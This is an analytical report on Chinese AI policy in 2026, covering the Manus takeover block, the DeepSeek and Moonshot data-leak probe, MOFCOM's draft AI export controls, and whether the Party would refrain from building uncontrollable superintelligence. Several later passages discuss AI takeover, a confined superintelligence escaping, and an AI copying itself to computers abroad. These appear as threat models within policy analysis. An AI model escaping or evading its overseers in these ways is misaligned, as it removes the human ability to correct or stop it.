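State media presented the Manus order as a clarification. Wong reports in *Is China’s Manus block a warning for other AI firms* that Yuyuan Tantian urged AI companies to "go global when ready". Global Times argued that clear security boundaries would reassure investors who followed the rules. Zhu argued along similar lines and added that the European Union and the United States also screen investments.

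The comparison with other countries is fair, but the claim about clarity is weak because the order gave no reasons. Investors know that one deal was unacceptable but have to guess about the next. The order also came after the buyer had paid. A venture capital fund makes most of its profit when a start-up lists on a stock exchange or a larger company buys it, so the prospect of a sale is worth less to the fund from the start if the state might later reverse it.

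The first effects seem to be what officials wanted. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted a chill in the Chinese AI sector, and *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that founders have dropped plans to move abroad or raise Western money. The Next Web reported that Moonshot and several other start-ups were considering moving their legal registration back to mainland China. They had also seen signs that companies registered offshore would find it harder to get approval to list on a Chinese stock market.

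Critics expect the measures to encourage people to leave China before they start a company. The Manus order was based on work done in China, and the June rules apply to investors in China. Someone who hopes to sell a startup to an American company one day therefore has a reason to emigrate first and start development in Singapore or San Francisco. Bloomberg made a similar point about young engineers and the travel curbs.

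Both effects can occur together because they concern different people. A founder with 50 engineers in Beijing is now less likely to be able to move the company abroad, while a graduate student with an idea has more reason to leave. The dropped plans and possible returns are evidence only about founders who already have companies in China. Early departures will be harder to detect, since a company that a Chinese graduate founds in California does not appear in any count of start-ups that left China.

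A failed sale need not ruin a company, since Manus's investors came back and its reported value doubled. But Manus was already earning more than $100 million a year and had Tencent's backing. A smaller start-up that needed a foreign buyer to survive might have closed.

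## Controls on data and models leaving China

A company's user data and models can leave China even when the company and its researchers stay. The CAC polices data transfers abroad, and MOFCOM, the commerce ministry, proposed in October 2026 extending its export controls to the most advanced AI models.

### The investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI

On 10 September 2026 the American AI company Anthropic published a report accusing seven Chinese developers of relaying their customers' requests to its Claude models. It said they did this for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Within two weeks, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the CAC was investigating two of the seven over sensitive user data that might have reached Anthropic. The article cited unnamed people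 with knowledge of the matter.

Suppose a lawyer in Shanghai asks Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot, to summarise a contract. If Anthropic is right, Moonshot may have forwarded the request to Claude through a fraudulent account and collected the answer, sending the contract to an American company without the lawyer's knowledge. The CAC worries about data such as the contract leaving China, whereas Anthropic objects to Claude's answers being sent there.

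The CAC summoned all seven companies and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million, or about 80%, of the roughly 190 million exchanges Anthropic counted, compared with about 23 million for Moonshot and just over 12 million for DeepSeek. Jing Yang, one of the reporters who broke the story, said investigators concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. A regulator that mainly wanted to stop distillation would probably have started with Alibaba, so the CAC seems more concerned about the leaked data.

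The relaying would have been hard to notice. Anthropic found almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot in one ten-day period, spread across 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than six requests per account per day, which looks like ordinary use.

If the companies did this, they probably broke Chinese rules whatever their motive. Article 11 of the Interim Measures forbids providers from passing users' inputs to others unlawfully. They may also have broken the rule against building on unfiled models, since Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

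As of 22 September the investigation was still open and the CAC had not decided on a penalty. Neither company had commented publicly. The allegation comes from an American competitor, and questions from Chinese officials don't confirm it. The investigation did not stop DeepSeek from registering models for release abroad a month later with MOFCOM, a separate agency with a different role.

### The meetings of mid-2026

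During the summer, MOFCOM had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and NDRC officials also attended. Participants considered limits on both closed and open-weight models, which might apply only to future models, according to two of the people who spoke to Reuters. Only one person mentioned a proposal to make any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. Reuters, in a story carried by The Straits Times, could not establish how the restrictions would work or whether they would ever take effect.

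MOFCOM also consulted chipmakers, according to a second press report summarised in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. The report's two sources said the ministry wanted to keep advanced technology and promising start-ups out of Western hands, and had discussed limiting the transfer of important training data.

The most detailed proposal from this period did not come from the ministry. In May, Chinese legal experts held a roundtable on regulating open-source AI, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. The participants suggested three tiers:

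| Type of open-source AI | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Basic tools | A simple filing |
| More advanced technology | A security review |
| The most sensitive frontier models | No public release, or use only within China |

Some later accounts don't clearly separate this proposal from the government's plans. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, says MOFCOM proposed simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring for stronger ones. Reuters mentioned the scholars' tiers only as a hint of what officials might do. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, written at about the same time, is more careful and treats the roundtable's scheme as unofficial.

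The scholars' strictest tier would have been awkward for a government that promotes open models. In July, Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI in a speech at the World AI Conference, according to the hosts of the Trivium China Podcast. In September, MOFCOM's assistant minister Zhang Li said that Chinese AI models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide, according to 羊城派's *商务部：中国的人工智能大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). Downloads overstate the number of users, since one company's software may fetch the same model many times. Still, the ministry was presenting the spread of Chinese models as an achievement while preparing to control their export.

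### The draft of 16 October

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has kept a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001. According to MOFCOM's July 2025 explanation of the catalogue, nobody may export prohibited technologies, and companies need a licence to export restricted ones. They can export any other technology freely as long as they register the contract.

The ministry's previous revision, in July 2025, added one technology (for making battery cathode materials), removed three and changed one, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025).

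The new draft, announced jointly by MOFCOM and the science ministry in 商务部 (2026), would add 40 technologies to China's export controls: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. It would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

*Beijing's Turn* (Token Runner, 2026) goes through the technical annex item by item. The table lists the main AI entries, drawing on that account, the ministry's statements and press reports.

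| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service | Ban |
| Agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Ban |
| AI that generates malicious code and alters it | Ban |
| Large models trained on "important data", whatever their size | Licence |
| Large models above a threshold for training compute, parameters or ability | Licence |
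| Agent systems above set levels, such as 20-step planning, 60 agents working at once and 200 tools | Licence |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Licence |
| Design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, and advanced packaging | Licence |
| Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips | Licence |

"Core data" is the most sensitive category in China's 2021 Data Security Law, one level above "important data". It covers data that concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. A chatbot trained on web pages and books would not normally contain core data, but a model trained on detailed records of the power grid might.

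### The ministry's reasons

A MOFCOM spokesperson gave the official reasons in a statement that 凤凰网 carries in full. The aims include preventing misuse and "ensuring that AI always remains under human control". The spokesperson's examples involve people misusing AI, although the second aim sounds like a concern about AI escaping its operators. The spokesperson warned that malicious-code tools could help "non-state actors or malicious entities" attack critical infrastructure, defence systems and government networks.

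The English version in Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) also includes the phrase "the risk of losing control over technologies and their improper proliferation". The ministry applied this phrase to all three fields in the draft. Because these include photovoltaic technology, which nobody expects to act outside human control, the phrase must at least partly refer to the state losing control over who has the technology.

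The spokesperson separately called for international cooperation on the risks of AI spreading and getting out of control. The draft does little about the risk of losing control. It would control exports of very capable models and agent systems, but companies could still build and use them in China without an export licence. None of the reported thresholds depends on whether the developer could shut the system down.

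Supporters of the draft give more ordinary economic reasons. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told the Global Times that the catalogue helps stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, sees it as a response to Western countries' own demands for technological sovereignty (Chan, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, 2026). These reasons explain why the draft includes chip design and solar manufacturing better than a fear of dangerous AI does.

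### Which models need a licence

A large model would need a licence if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training;
- its ability is at a "globally leading level", which the annex defines as the top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

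Token Runner, Chan and Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, all connect the conditions with "or", so a company can stay well below the compute threshold and still need a licence.

A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computing in the main training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads, often a word or part of one. "Active" parameters are those the model uses for each token. Many recent models split their parameters into groups called "experts" and use only a few groups at a time, so they have far fewer active parameters than total parameters. The 6 comes from about two operations per active parameter to process a token and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

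Take a model with 40 billion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^24 operations

This is about 1/28 of the threshold. To reach 10^26 operations with the same number of active parameters, the developer would have to train the model on more than 400 trillion tokens.

The example is close to a real model. DeepSeek's technical report for V3, released in December 2024, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which works out at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. V3 is no longer current, but it drew worldwide attention to DeepSeek as the base for R1. A model trained with similar computing today would need a licence if it made the top ten, even though it would be far below the compute threshold. (The rule of thumb leaves out computing spent on later reinforcement learning, which can be large for reasoning models.)

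MOFCOM has not named any models, but the largest current Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, appear to meet the condition on parameter count alone. Chan reports that both have more than 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 might also meet the top-ten test, since Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, places it near the top on coding and agentic tasks.

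The top-ten condition is likely to cause the most disputes. A model may rank third for mathematics and thirtieth for general conversation, and some rankings list several versions of the same model separately, so a company could reasonably disagree with an official about which ranking counts. Whether a model meets the condition can also change without any action by the ministry. A model that ranks eighth in March may need a licence then, but not in September if better models have pushed it to fourteenth.

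That flexibility is useful because fixed numbers go out of date as companies build larger models and learn to do more with less computing. The Biden administration used the same figure of 10^26 operations in a January 2025 rule on exporting closed model weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. A ranking can cover an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss, though it makes the rule harder for companies to predict.

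### Exports that need no licence

MOFCOM would not restrict every way of selling a large model to foreigners. Its spokesperson said that it depends mainly on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. If a software company in Berlin uses a Chinese model through an API, website or app, it sends questions to the provider and receives answers, while the model stays on the provider's computers.

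| How a restricted model reaches people abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or software sold as an online service | Outside the controls |
| Small version running on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Provider's own cloud servers abroad | Controlled, but can qualify for automatic licensing |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Controlled as a technology export |
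| New open-source release | Controlled, but automatic licensing applies |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |

The spokesperson's reasoning doesn't apply to the small version on a device, because that model does leave China. Officials probably consider a version small enough for a phone less sensitive.

The exemption for APIs and apps applies to models on the restricted list. The spokesperson did not extend it to banned technologies, so a company may not be allowed to offer foreigners API access to a model trained on core data.

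The draft is therefore much milder than the summer's headlines suggested. Under it, foreigners could still use even a restricted model through an API, whereas Reuters had reported talks on limiting overseas "access" to the best Chinese models. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters story, carried by AsiaOne, concludes that Chinese developers could keep expanding abroad while Beijing gained more oversight of technology transfers.

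The United States briefly went further in June, when it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide. The US government later lifted the restriction on Fable. MOFCOM's draft avoids this problem because its rules do not depend on who the user is.

API access also limits how much the controls can protect. A foreign competitor could collect a Chinese model's answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation, which Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using on Claude. The competitor would not get the original weights or training methods, but it might copy some of the model's abilities without anyone exporting a restricted technology.

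### Registration

One part of the policy took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register on a MOFCOM website before exporting any of the 40 listed technologies. The requirement also covers exports already under way on that date and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad or license it for use there. They must also register if the technology's owner, or whoever actually controls it, becomes foreign, which would cover a takeover like the one Meta attempted with Manus. MOFCOM can add other situations by issuing a notice.

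The form requires details of the exporter, recipient, destination, technology, intended use and expected value. Companies have to decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. If a model is near the top-ten threshold, registering is probably safer than having to justify to the ministry later why the company didn't.

Registration gives MOFCOM advance information about exports, including how many companies the new controls would affect. Token Runner points out that registration is not a licence, but the ministry can use the information to revise the list or intervene in a particular deal.

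### DeepSeek and MiniMax

On 22 October the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) calls this state approval. That may be too strong, because the published procedure requires only registration, though officials may have given the companies further assurances in private.

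The evidence is better for MiniMax than for DeepSeek. According to Token Runner, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had completed registration for the open-source release and overseas licensing of some models. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that the registration covers some recent models and some unreleased ones. Claims about DeepSeek's registration come from the Yuyuan Tantian post, and DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters' request for comment.

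The announcement came only six days after the draft. State media had reason to publicise it quickly because people were asking whether China was turning away from open technology. 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) quotes the post's answer that the catalogue draws a boundary and is not simply a restriction on AI exports. The founder of a start-up that sells AI to foreign businesses told 财联社 that small companies had previously been cautious abroad because they had to guess what was allowed. A brokerage analyst in the same article said some foreign customers had been holding back because of legal risks.

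Two quick registrations are encouraging for Chinese developers, but the companies are among the country's best known, so their experience is weak evidence of how MOFCOM would treat an unknown start-up or a model with unusual hacking ability. The registrations also took place under the temporary system, before anyone needed a licence.

### When the final rules might arrive

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. As of 28 October, MOFCOM had published neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue, according to Token Runner. Officials released the draft of the previous revision in January 2025 (Changzhou's commerce bureau posted a copy) and the final version on 15 July. At the same pace, the AI controls would become final in about April 2027. A final version before the end of 2026 would be unusually fast, especially since this draft is much longer.

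Until then, MOFCOM can change the thresholds in response to comments. A higher parameter limit would exempt some of the largest Chinese models from the controls, and clearer instructions on rankings would remove much of the uncertainty. Companies with models near the limits had good reason to comment on both.

### What happens to open-weight models

Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights for anyone to download in July, so they appear to be exempt as public technology even though the model has more than 2 trillion parameters. The exemption does not cover what Moonshot kept private, such as unpublished training methods. MOFCOM could still require a licence to export those if they are on the restricted list.

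A future model of the same size would need a licence before its developer could publish the weights. The ministry proposes to make that licence automatic, and its spokesperson said companies would "basically" be able to export as soon as they reported. If officials keep to this, most releases should continue with an extra form and perhaps a short delay. Four days after the draft appeared, DeepSeek fully open-sourced DeepInfer, its internal software for running models, according to a headline in 第一财经. This is a small sign that the draft had not deterred the company from open releases.

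The draft treats open release more favourably than some private sales. Suppose a German bank wants to run a restricted Chinese model on its own servers to keep customer data in-house. The developer needs an export licence to install a closed version for the bank. But if it publishes the weights with an automatic licence, anyone can download them, including the bank. The draft therefore seems intended mainly to protect training methods, chip designs and the ownership of companies while letting Chinese models spread, rather than to keep model weights away from foreigners.

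The licence requirement would create a risk for open models because it would give officials a new opportunity to intervene. A company cannot recall weights once thousands of people have copies, so the government has to act before release if it wants to stop them from spreading. With the requirement in place, officials could stop granting licences automatically for a particular kind of model without building a new system.

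If China restricts exports of its best general-purpose models, the most likely reason is their cyber ability, since Chinese officials worry about American models that can find and exploit software flaws. The draft would ban exports of AI for generating malicious code, but any strong coding model can probably write some. Officials could apply the ban only to specialised attack tools, or interpret it broadly enough to cover the best general-purpose models. Automatic licensing would not help a developer whose model is on the banned list.

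Gradient Flow did not expect Chinese open models to disappear, but in the summer it advised readers to stop taking every future release for granted. The October draft supports both points. Companies that depend on Chinese models can keep the versions they have downloaded, but they can be less sure that the most capable future versions will also be open.

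## The argument that the Party will not build what it cannot control

The controls on researchers, takeovers and exports mostly keep Chinese technology out of foreign hands. Some people who worry about advanced AI think the Party's desire for control will also stop China from building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They reason that such a system could take power away from the Party.

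Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is probably the argument's best-known supporter. He is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and he uses the argument to answer Americans who say that regulating AI at home would let China win. It has four premises:

1. The Party puts staying in power above its other goals.
2. A superintelligence would not stay under the Party's command.
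3. The Party's leaders know this.
4. They can stop Chinese companies from building one.

In the stronger version of this argument, the Party will hold back from building AI it cannot control regardless of what other countries do, while in the weaker version it will agree to limits if other countries accept them too.

Tegmark defends the stronger version. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), an essay and online discussion, he expects China and the United States each to prevent uncontrollable AGI (AI that matches humans across most intellectual work) at home out of self-interest, even without a treaty. He expects the two would then press other countries to do the same. In *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, a Democracy Now! interview from the summer of 2026, he said the Chinese government "will never tolerate" a company making something that would overthrow it.

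Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, makes a broader claim that does not depend on the Party. "All countries want to prevent that," he said of an AI takeover, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. He thinks a country that found a good way to prevent a takeover would gladly share the method.

The argument predates ChatGPT. Soon after the State Council published its 2017 AI plan, the South China Morning Post column *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* warned that winning the race to superintelligence could cost the Party its power. The column still concluded that China had to compete because the Americans and others were in the race.

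His conclusion follows only if the Party's leaders also fear losing control of their own AI more than they fear falling behind, a premise missing from the list.

### Musk's warning and the 2023 rules

Tegmark has supported the argument with a story he heard from Elon Musk. In the story, Musk told senior Chinese officials that a superintelligence built in China would run the country instead of the Party. The officials had not thought of this, and China soon issued its first AI regulations. The details vary between tellings.

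| Account | When Musk gave the warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 5 June 2023 | His visit the week before | He understood that China would start regulating AI |
| Musk, 12 July 2023 | The same visit | He thought officials were "taking action on regulation" |
| Tegmark, late 2024 | "Early 2023" | China's first AI regulations in less than a month |
| Tegmark, late 2025 | Spring 2023 | The first regulations "within a month or so" |

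Musk's June account is in AFP's *Musk says China detailed plans to regulate AI* (2023), and his July account is in Butts's *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’*. Tegmark's two versions are in CNBC's *China’s AI balancing act* and The Cognitive Revolution's debate transcript, *Superintelligence*.

The dates do not support the claim that Musk's warning led to the rules. The CAC had published its draft seven weeks before he arrived at the end of May 2023, and a CAC meeting had approved a revised text a week before he arrived. The final rules appeared about six weeks after his arrival, not "less than a month", and they were not China's first, since two earlier sets of AI rules were already in force.

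In Musk's earliest account, he was the one who received information. He left the talks understanding that China would regulate AI, and AFP thought he was probably referring to the draft. His hosts may simply have told him about work they had nearly finished.

The content of the rules also casts doubt on the story. Officials softened the draft, as the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) noted at the time. If a warning about superintelligence had alarmed them, they would probably have tightened it or added a clause about human control.

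The story's timing would work if Musk had spoken to officials in March 2023, because the April draft would have followed within about a month. But he said publicly that he gave the warning during his May visit, and neither his statements that summer nor the news reports of them mention an earlier meeting. Tegmark was repeating someone else's anecdote more than a year later, and he may have misremembered the timing. Even a documented meeting in March would not show that Musk caused the draft, because the CAC was already responding to ChatGPT.

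Musk probably did give the warning, since he described it in public within days of leaving China. He said he had called a superintelligence developed there "a risk to the sovereignty of the Chinese government". The officials' reaction is much less certain. Official Chinese channels reported Musk's praise for the country's "vitality and promise", and Tesla published no account of the meetings. CNBC asked the foreign ministry and Tesla about the anecdote but reported no answer from either.

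Musk also had business reasons to speak well of his hosts, since Tesla has a factory in Shanghai. He admitted to "some vested interests in China" during the July discussion, as Edgerton reported for Bloomberg. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who led the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, doubted in the same discussion that the Party would be so cooperative.

The story is therefore modest evidence for the third premise. Some senior officials had heard the argument by June 2023, and according to Musk they took it seriously. If Tegmark's version of their reaction is right, they had not considered it before. Nothing in the story suggests that they changed any policy.

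### Staying in power may require advanced AI

Few people dispute that the Party puts its own rule first, but that priority could also give it strong reasons to build advanced AI. According to NTD, Gallagher feared the Party would use the technology to "perfect a technical totalitarian surveillance state". A system that could read every message in the country and predict where the next protest would start would be very useful to an authoritarian government.

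The Party's rule also depends on prosperity and national strength. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) describes Xi Jinping as wanting AI to revive the economy and transform the military, although the disruption "may be more than the party-state can stomach". By one cited estimate, AI and related technologies could displace about 26% of existing Chinese jobs over two decades. The Party could plausibly respond to these pressures by slowing AI down or speeding it up.

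Tegmark accepts that China will build powerful AI. He expects it to develop "tool AI" quickly but stop short of superintelligence. He defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. Some readers of his essay found this definition too loose. One pointed out that it would cover an agent working independently, as long as someone could control it in some sense. Another wrote that even a harmless assistant, if capable enough, would be "one query away" from writing catastrophic code. If the boundary between tool AI and superintelligence is unclear, a government could cross it while believing it was still building tools.

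Strict censorship does not imply caution about AI capability either. Tegmark, speaking to Democracy Now!, cited China's rules on AI companions and on labelling AI-generated content as evidence that it is willing to restrain its companies. Those rules deal with emotional dependence and deception, so a company could obey them and still train the most capable model in the world.

The South China Morning Post's columnist gave an early example of what the censors care about, in which a Chinese platform removed a chatbot that had answered a question about the Chinese dream with "To live in America". The answer was politically embarrassing, but the chatbot did not threaten anyone's control of the country. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, argues that Chinese officials still think of control mainly as the Party's command over information, data and social order.

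Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told CNBC that people had also predicted the Party would limit the internet to protect its rule, and that those predictions "all proved to be false". She expects China to try to dominate AGI while restricting what the technology may do inside the country.

Her comparison is good evidence that the Party will accept a risky technology if it thinks it can manage the risk. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the internet carries messages between people and has no plans of its own. Officials could control it by controlling the companies that ran it. According to the second premise, that method would not work on a system much cleverer than the officials.

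### Expecting an obedient superintelligence

A South China Morning Post columnist discussed a "god-slave" scenario, in which the first country to develop a superintelligence keeps it confined and makes it work. He thought a totalitarian government was more likely to try this than a company such as Google. But he also thought that a far superior mind might escape, and that confining it might leave it weaker than a rival country's system.

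Experts disagree so widely about the danger of losing control of AI that the Party could find support for almost any view. In the Cognitive Revolution debate, Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI remained unregulated, while Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, put the chance of disaster well below 1%. Ball argued that "superintelligence" has no settled meaning, and that systems could surpass people in mathematics, law and programming without posing the risks that Tegmark fears. He added that researchers would have to build at least large parts of such a system to find out whether it was safe.

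Tegmark answers that nobody has a convincing plan for controlling AGI, and his essay invites readers to produce one. A commenter called Noosphere89 outlined a plan to train a model on large amounts of data showing human values before it became capable enough to manipulate its evaluators. Tegmark objected that the plan had no proofs or numerical limits on risk, which regulators demand for aircraft and nuclear reactors.

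That is a good reason for the Party to worry, but it does not show that the Party is worried. Tegmark says letting a company build "uncontrollable AGI" is against the Party's interests. Hardly anyone would knowingly do that. The danger is that a developer or government builds a system it wrongly believes it can control, and the Party's wish to stay in control offers little protection against that mistake.

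### What the leaders believe

Chang and Hsiao report in *AI guru warns superintelligence could endanger humanity; praises China's AI governance* that Hinton said many Chinese officials understand the existential risks of AI well, which he linked to their engineering backgrounds. His invitations to speak in Shanghai show that some influential people want to hear about the subject. But the officials he met are unlikely to be typical of the leadership, since those with no interest in AI risk had little reason to meet him.

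The Party's media have carried similar warnings. In February 2026, China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under a headline that recommended going slowly. The newspaper noted that the views were not necessarily its own. In November the Party's theoretical journal warned that AI might threaten human survival. The Party's leaders are almost certainly aware of the idea.

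*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports an impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If senior officials share that view, they could sincerely agree that a superintelligence would be dangerous and still see no reason to slow down this year, because they don't expect one soon.

The security apparatus has more immediate worries than human extinction. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay in September 2026 that began with hostile forces using AI to stir up unrest. The essay did not mention extinction, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

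Tegmark concedes that the third premise is not yet fully true. In a reply to a reader of *The Hopium Wars*, he wrote that American and Chinese leaders had not understood what they stood to lose, and he blamed misleading claims that companies would learn to control AGI in time. His argument is therefore partly a prediction that the leaders will understand this before anyone builds the dangerous system.

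Even people who understand the danger may keep building AI. Musk signed a public letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to pause work on powerful models. That July, he launched the website of his AI company, xAI, on the same day he repeated his warning about superintelligence. The chief executive of Z.ai signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, according to the host of the Cognitive Revolution debate. A year later, the company wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports.

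### Stopping a training run

The fourth premise has the best evidence. Officials have reportedly made leading AI researchers ask permission to travel, and they forced Meta to give up Manus. A state that can stop researchers from travelling could also order a company to halt a training run. Training runs might even be easier to police than travel, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity for weeks or months, usually in large data centres.

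China has controls on chatbots, travel and takeovers, so President Trump was plainly wrong about those areas when he said in the summer of 2026 that the country has "virtually no controls" on AI. His claim is closer to the truth for model development inside companies' own laboratories, which the Interim Measures do not cover.

Officials also have to know which run to stop. According to the Asia Society's analysts, no Chinese body yet has both the expertise and the authority to decide that. Tegmark said he was confident that China watches DeepSeek and other AI companies much more closely than the United States watches its own, but public reports about DeepSeek do not describe officials monitoring its experiments.

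The Manus order came four months after the sale, still soon enough to reverse a merger. An order that late might be useless against an AI system that had already copied itself to computers abroad.

These are reasons to doubt that the state would act in time, but not to doubt its power over the companies. If the leaders became frightened enough, they could probably stop a known project within days.

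### Fear of an American lead

Whether the Party gains by holding back depends heavily on what it expects the United States to do. Invented scores make this easier to see. Suppose the Party values the possible outcomes like this:

- 100 points if China builds a superintelligence first and keeps control of it
- 60 points if nobody builds one
- 20 points if the United States builds one first and keeps control of it
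- 0 points if whoever builds it loses control

Let *p* be the chance that the first country to build a superintelligence can control it. The Party's expected scores are then:

| | The United States holds back | The United States would build |
|---|---|---|
| China holds back | 60 | 20*p* |
| China builds first | 100*p* | 100*p* |

If the United States holds back, China should build only if *p* is above 60%. With *p* at 10%, holding back is worth 60 points and building is worth 10. Tegmark told CNBC that China would have a reason not to build AGI "even if the U.S. didn't exist", and with these numbers he is right if *p* is low enough.

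If the United States is going to build one anyway, China does better by building first at any *p* above zero. At 10%, China gets 10 points by building first and 2 by holding back. Both scores are terrible, but holding back would not protect the Party from an American system that escaped control.

Tegmark would reply that each country's choice affects the other's. If China races, the United States will probably speed up, and both will spend less time on safety, which lowers *p*. Chinese restraint might also make American restraint more likely. These are serious points, but they make the case for holding back depend on how Washington responds. The conclusion that China might accept limits if others did is much easier to defend than the conclusion that it would hold back regardless.

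The events of September 2026 were a poor test of either version of the argument. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slowing frontier AI development worldwide, with China's cooperation. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes the Omdia analyst Lian Jye Su, who said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and called AI a "core sovereignty capability". A freeze would probably have preserved an American lead, so China could reject this pause and still be willing to accept one on other terms.

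The American government did not offer a slowdown either. Before meeting Xi that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and said China held the same position. Lee reports that the White House then announced that the two governments would hold talks on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. China has therefore not yet had to decide whether to match a real American limit.

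### What one would expect to observe

The argument is hard to test because much of the relevant evidence would be secret, but some kinds of behaviour would be more likely if it were true than if it were false.

| Subject | If the argument is true | If the argument is false |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Limits on training and internal use, and a duty to be able to shut a system down | Rules mainly about content, data and exports |
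| Self-improving AI | Officials restrict the research or require permission | Companies pursue it openly, with official support |
| Interventions | Officials halt a project because nobody can show that it is controllable | They intervene over politics, ownership or leaks |
| Public money | The state favours specialised tools over the most general systems | The state funds whoever is closest to the frontier |
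| Diplomacy | China proposes limits that others can verify, or accepts such limits | China agrees to talk but refuses any limit on capability |
| A serious accident | The government stops similar work elsewhere | It treats the accident as an ordinary security problem |

Many of the facts people cite could be true whether or not the argument is right. For example, Xi has said that AI must stay under human control, but a government could say this while racing to develop AI and mean that its own officials should be in charge. A low budget for AGI would also be ambiguous, since China might lack chips or doubt that AGI is near.

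The present behaviour of Chinese companies looks more like the right-hand column. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes them as trying to close the gap with American developers in AI that improves itself. But supporters of the argument can answer that the Party need not intervene until a system is close to uncontrollable. Until then, a government that intends to stop at the last moment would behave much like one that does not intend to stop.

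Preparations would help tell the two apart. A government that planned to stop in time would need inspectors who could recognise a dangerous model, a rule requiring laboratories to report alarming results, and an agency with the authority to halt work before a product reached the public. It would have to set these up well before it needed them, and outsiders would probably notice at least some.

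## What official documents say about AI escaping human control

If the Party planned to stop a dangerous AI project in time, signs would probably appear first in official documents. Since 2023, Chinese leaders, regulators and security officials have all discussed keeping AI under control, but their statements differ greatly in authority and do not always refer to the same kind of control.

| Text | Issued by | Force | Kind of control |
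|---|---|---|---|
| Security meeting, May 2023 | Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping | Sets priorities for officials | Mainly state control |
| Party decision, July 2024 | Central Committee | Officials must carry it out | State control over content, and unspecified AI safety |
| Speech, July 2026 | Xi | No legal duties | Human control over AI |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | CAC, NDRC and industry ministry | Policy guidance | Users' and developers' control over agents |
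| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | Standards committee TC260 | Voluntary | Human control over AI, alongside content control |
| Essay, September 2026 | State security minister Chen Yixin | No legal duties | Mainly state control |

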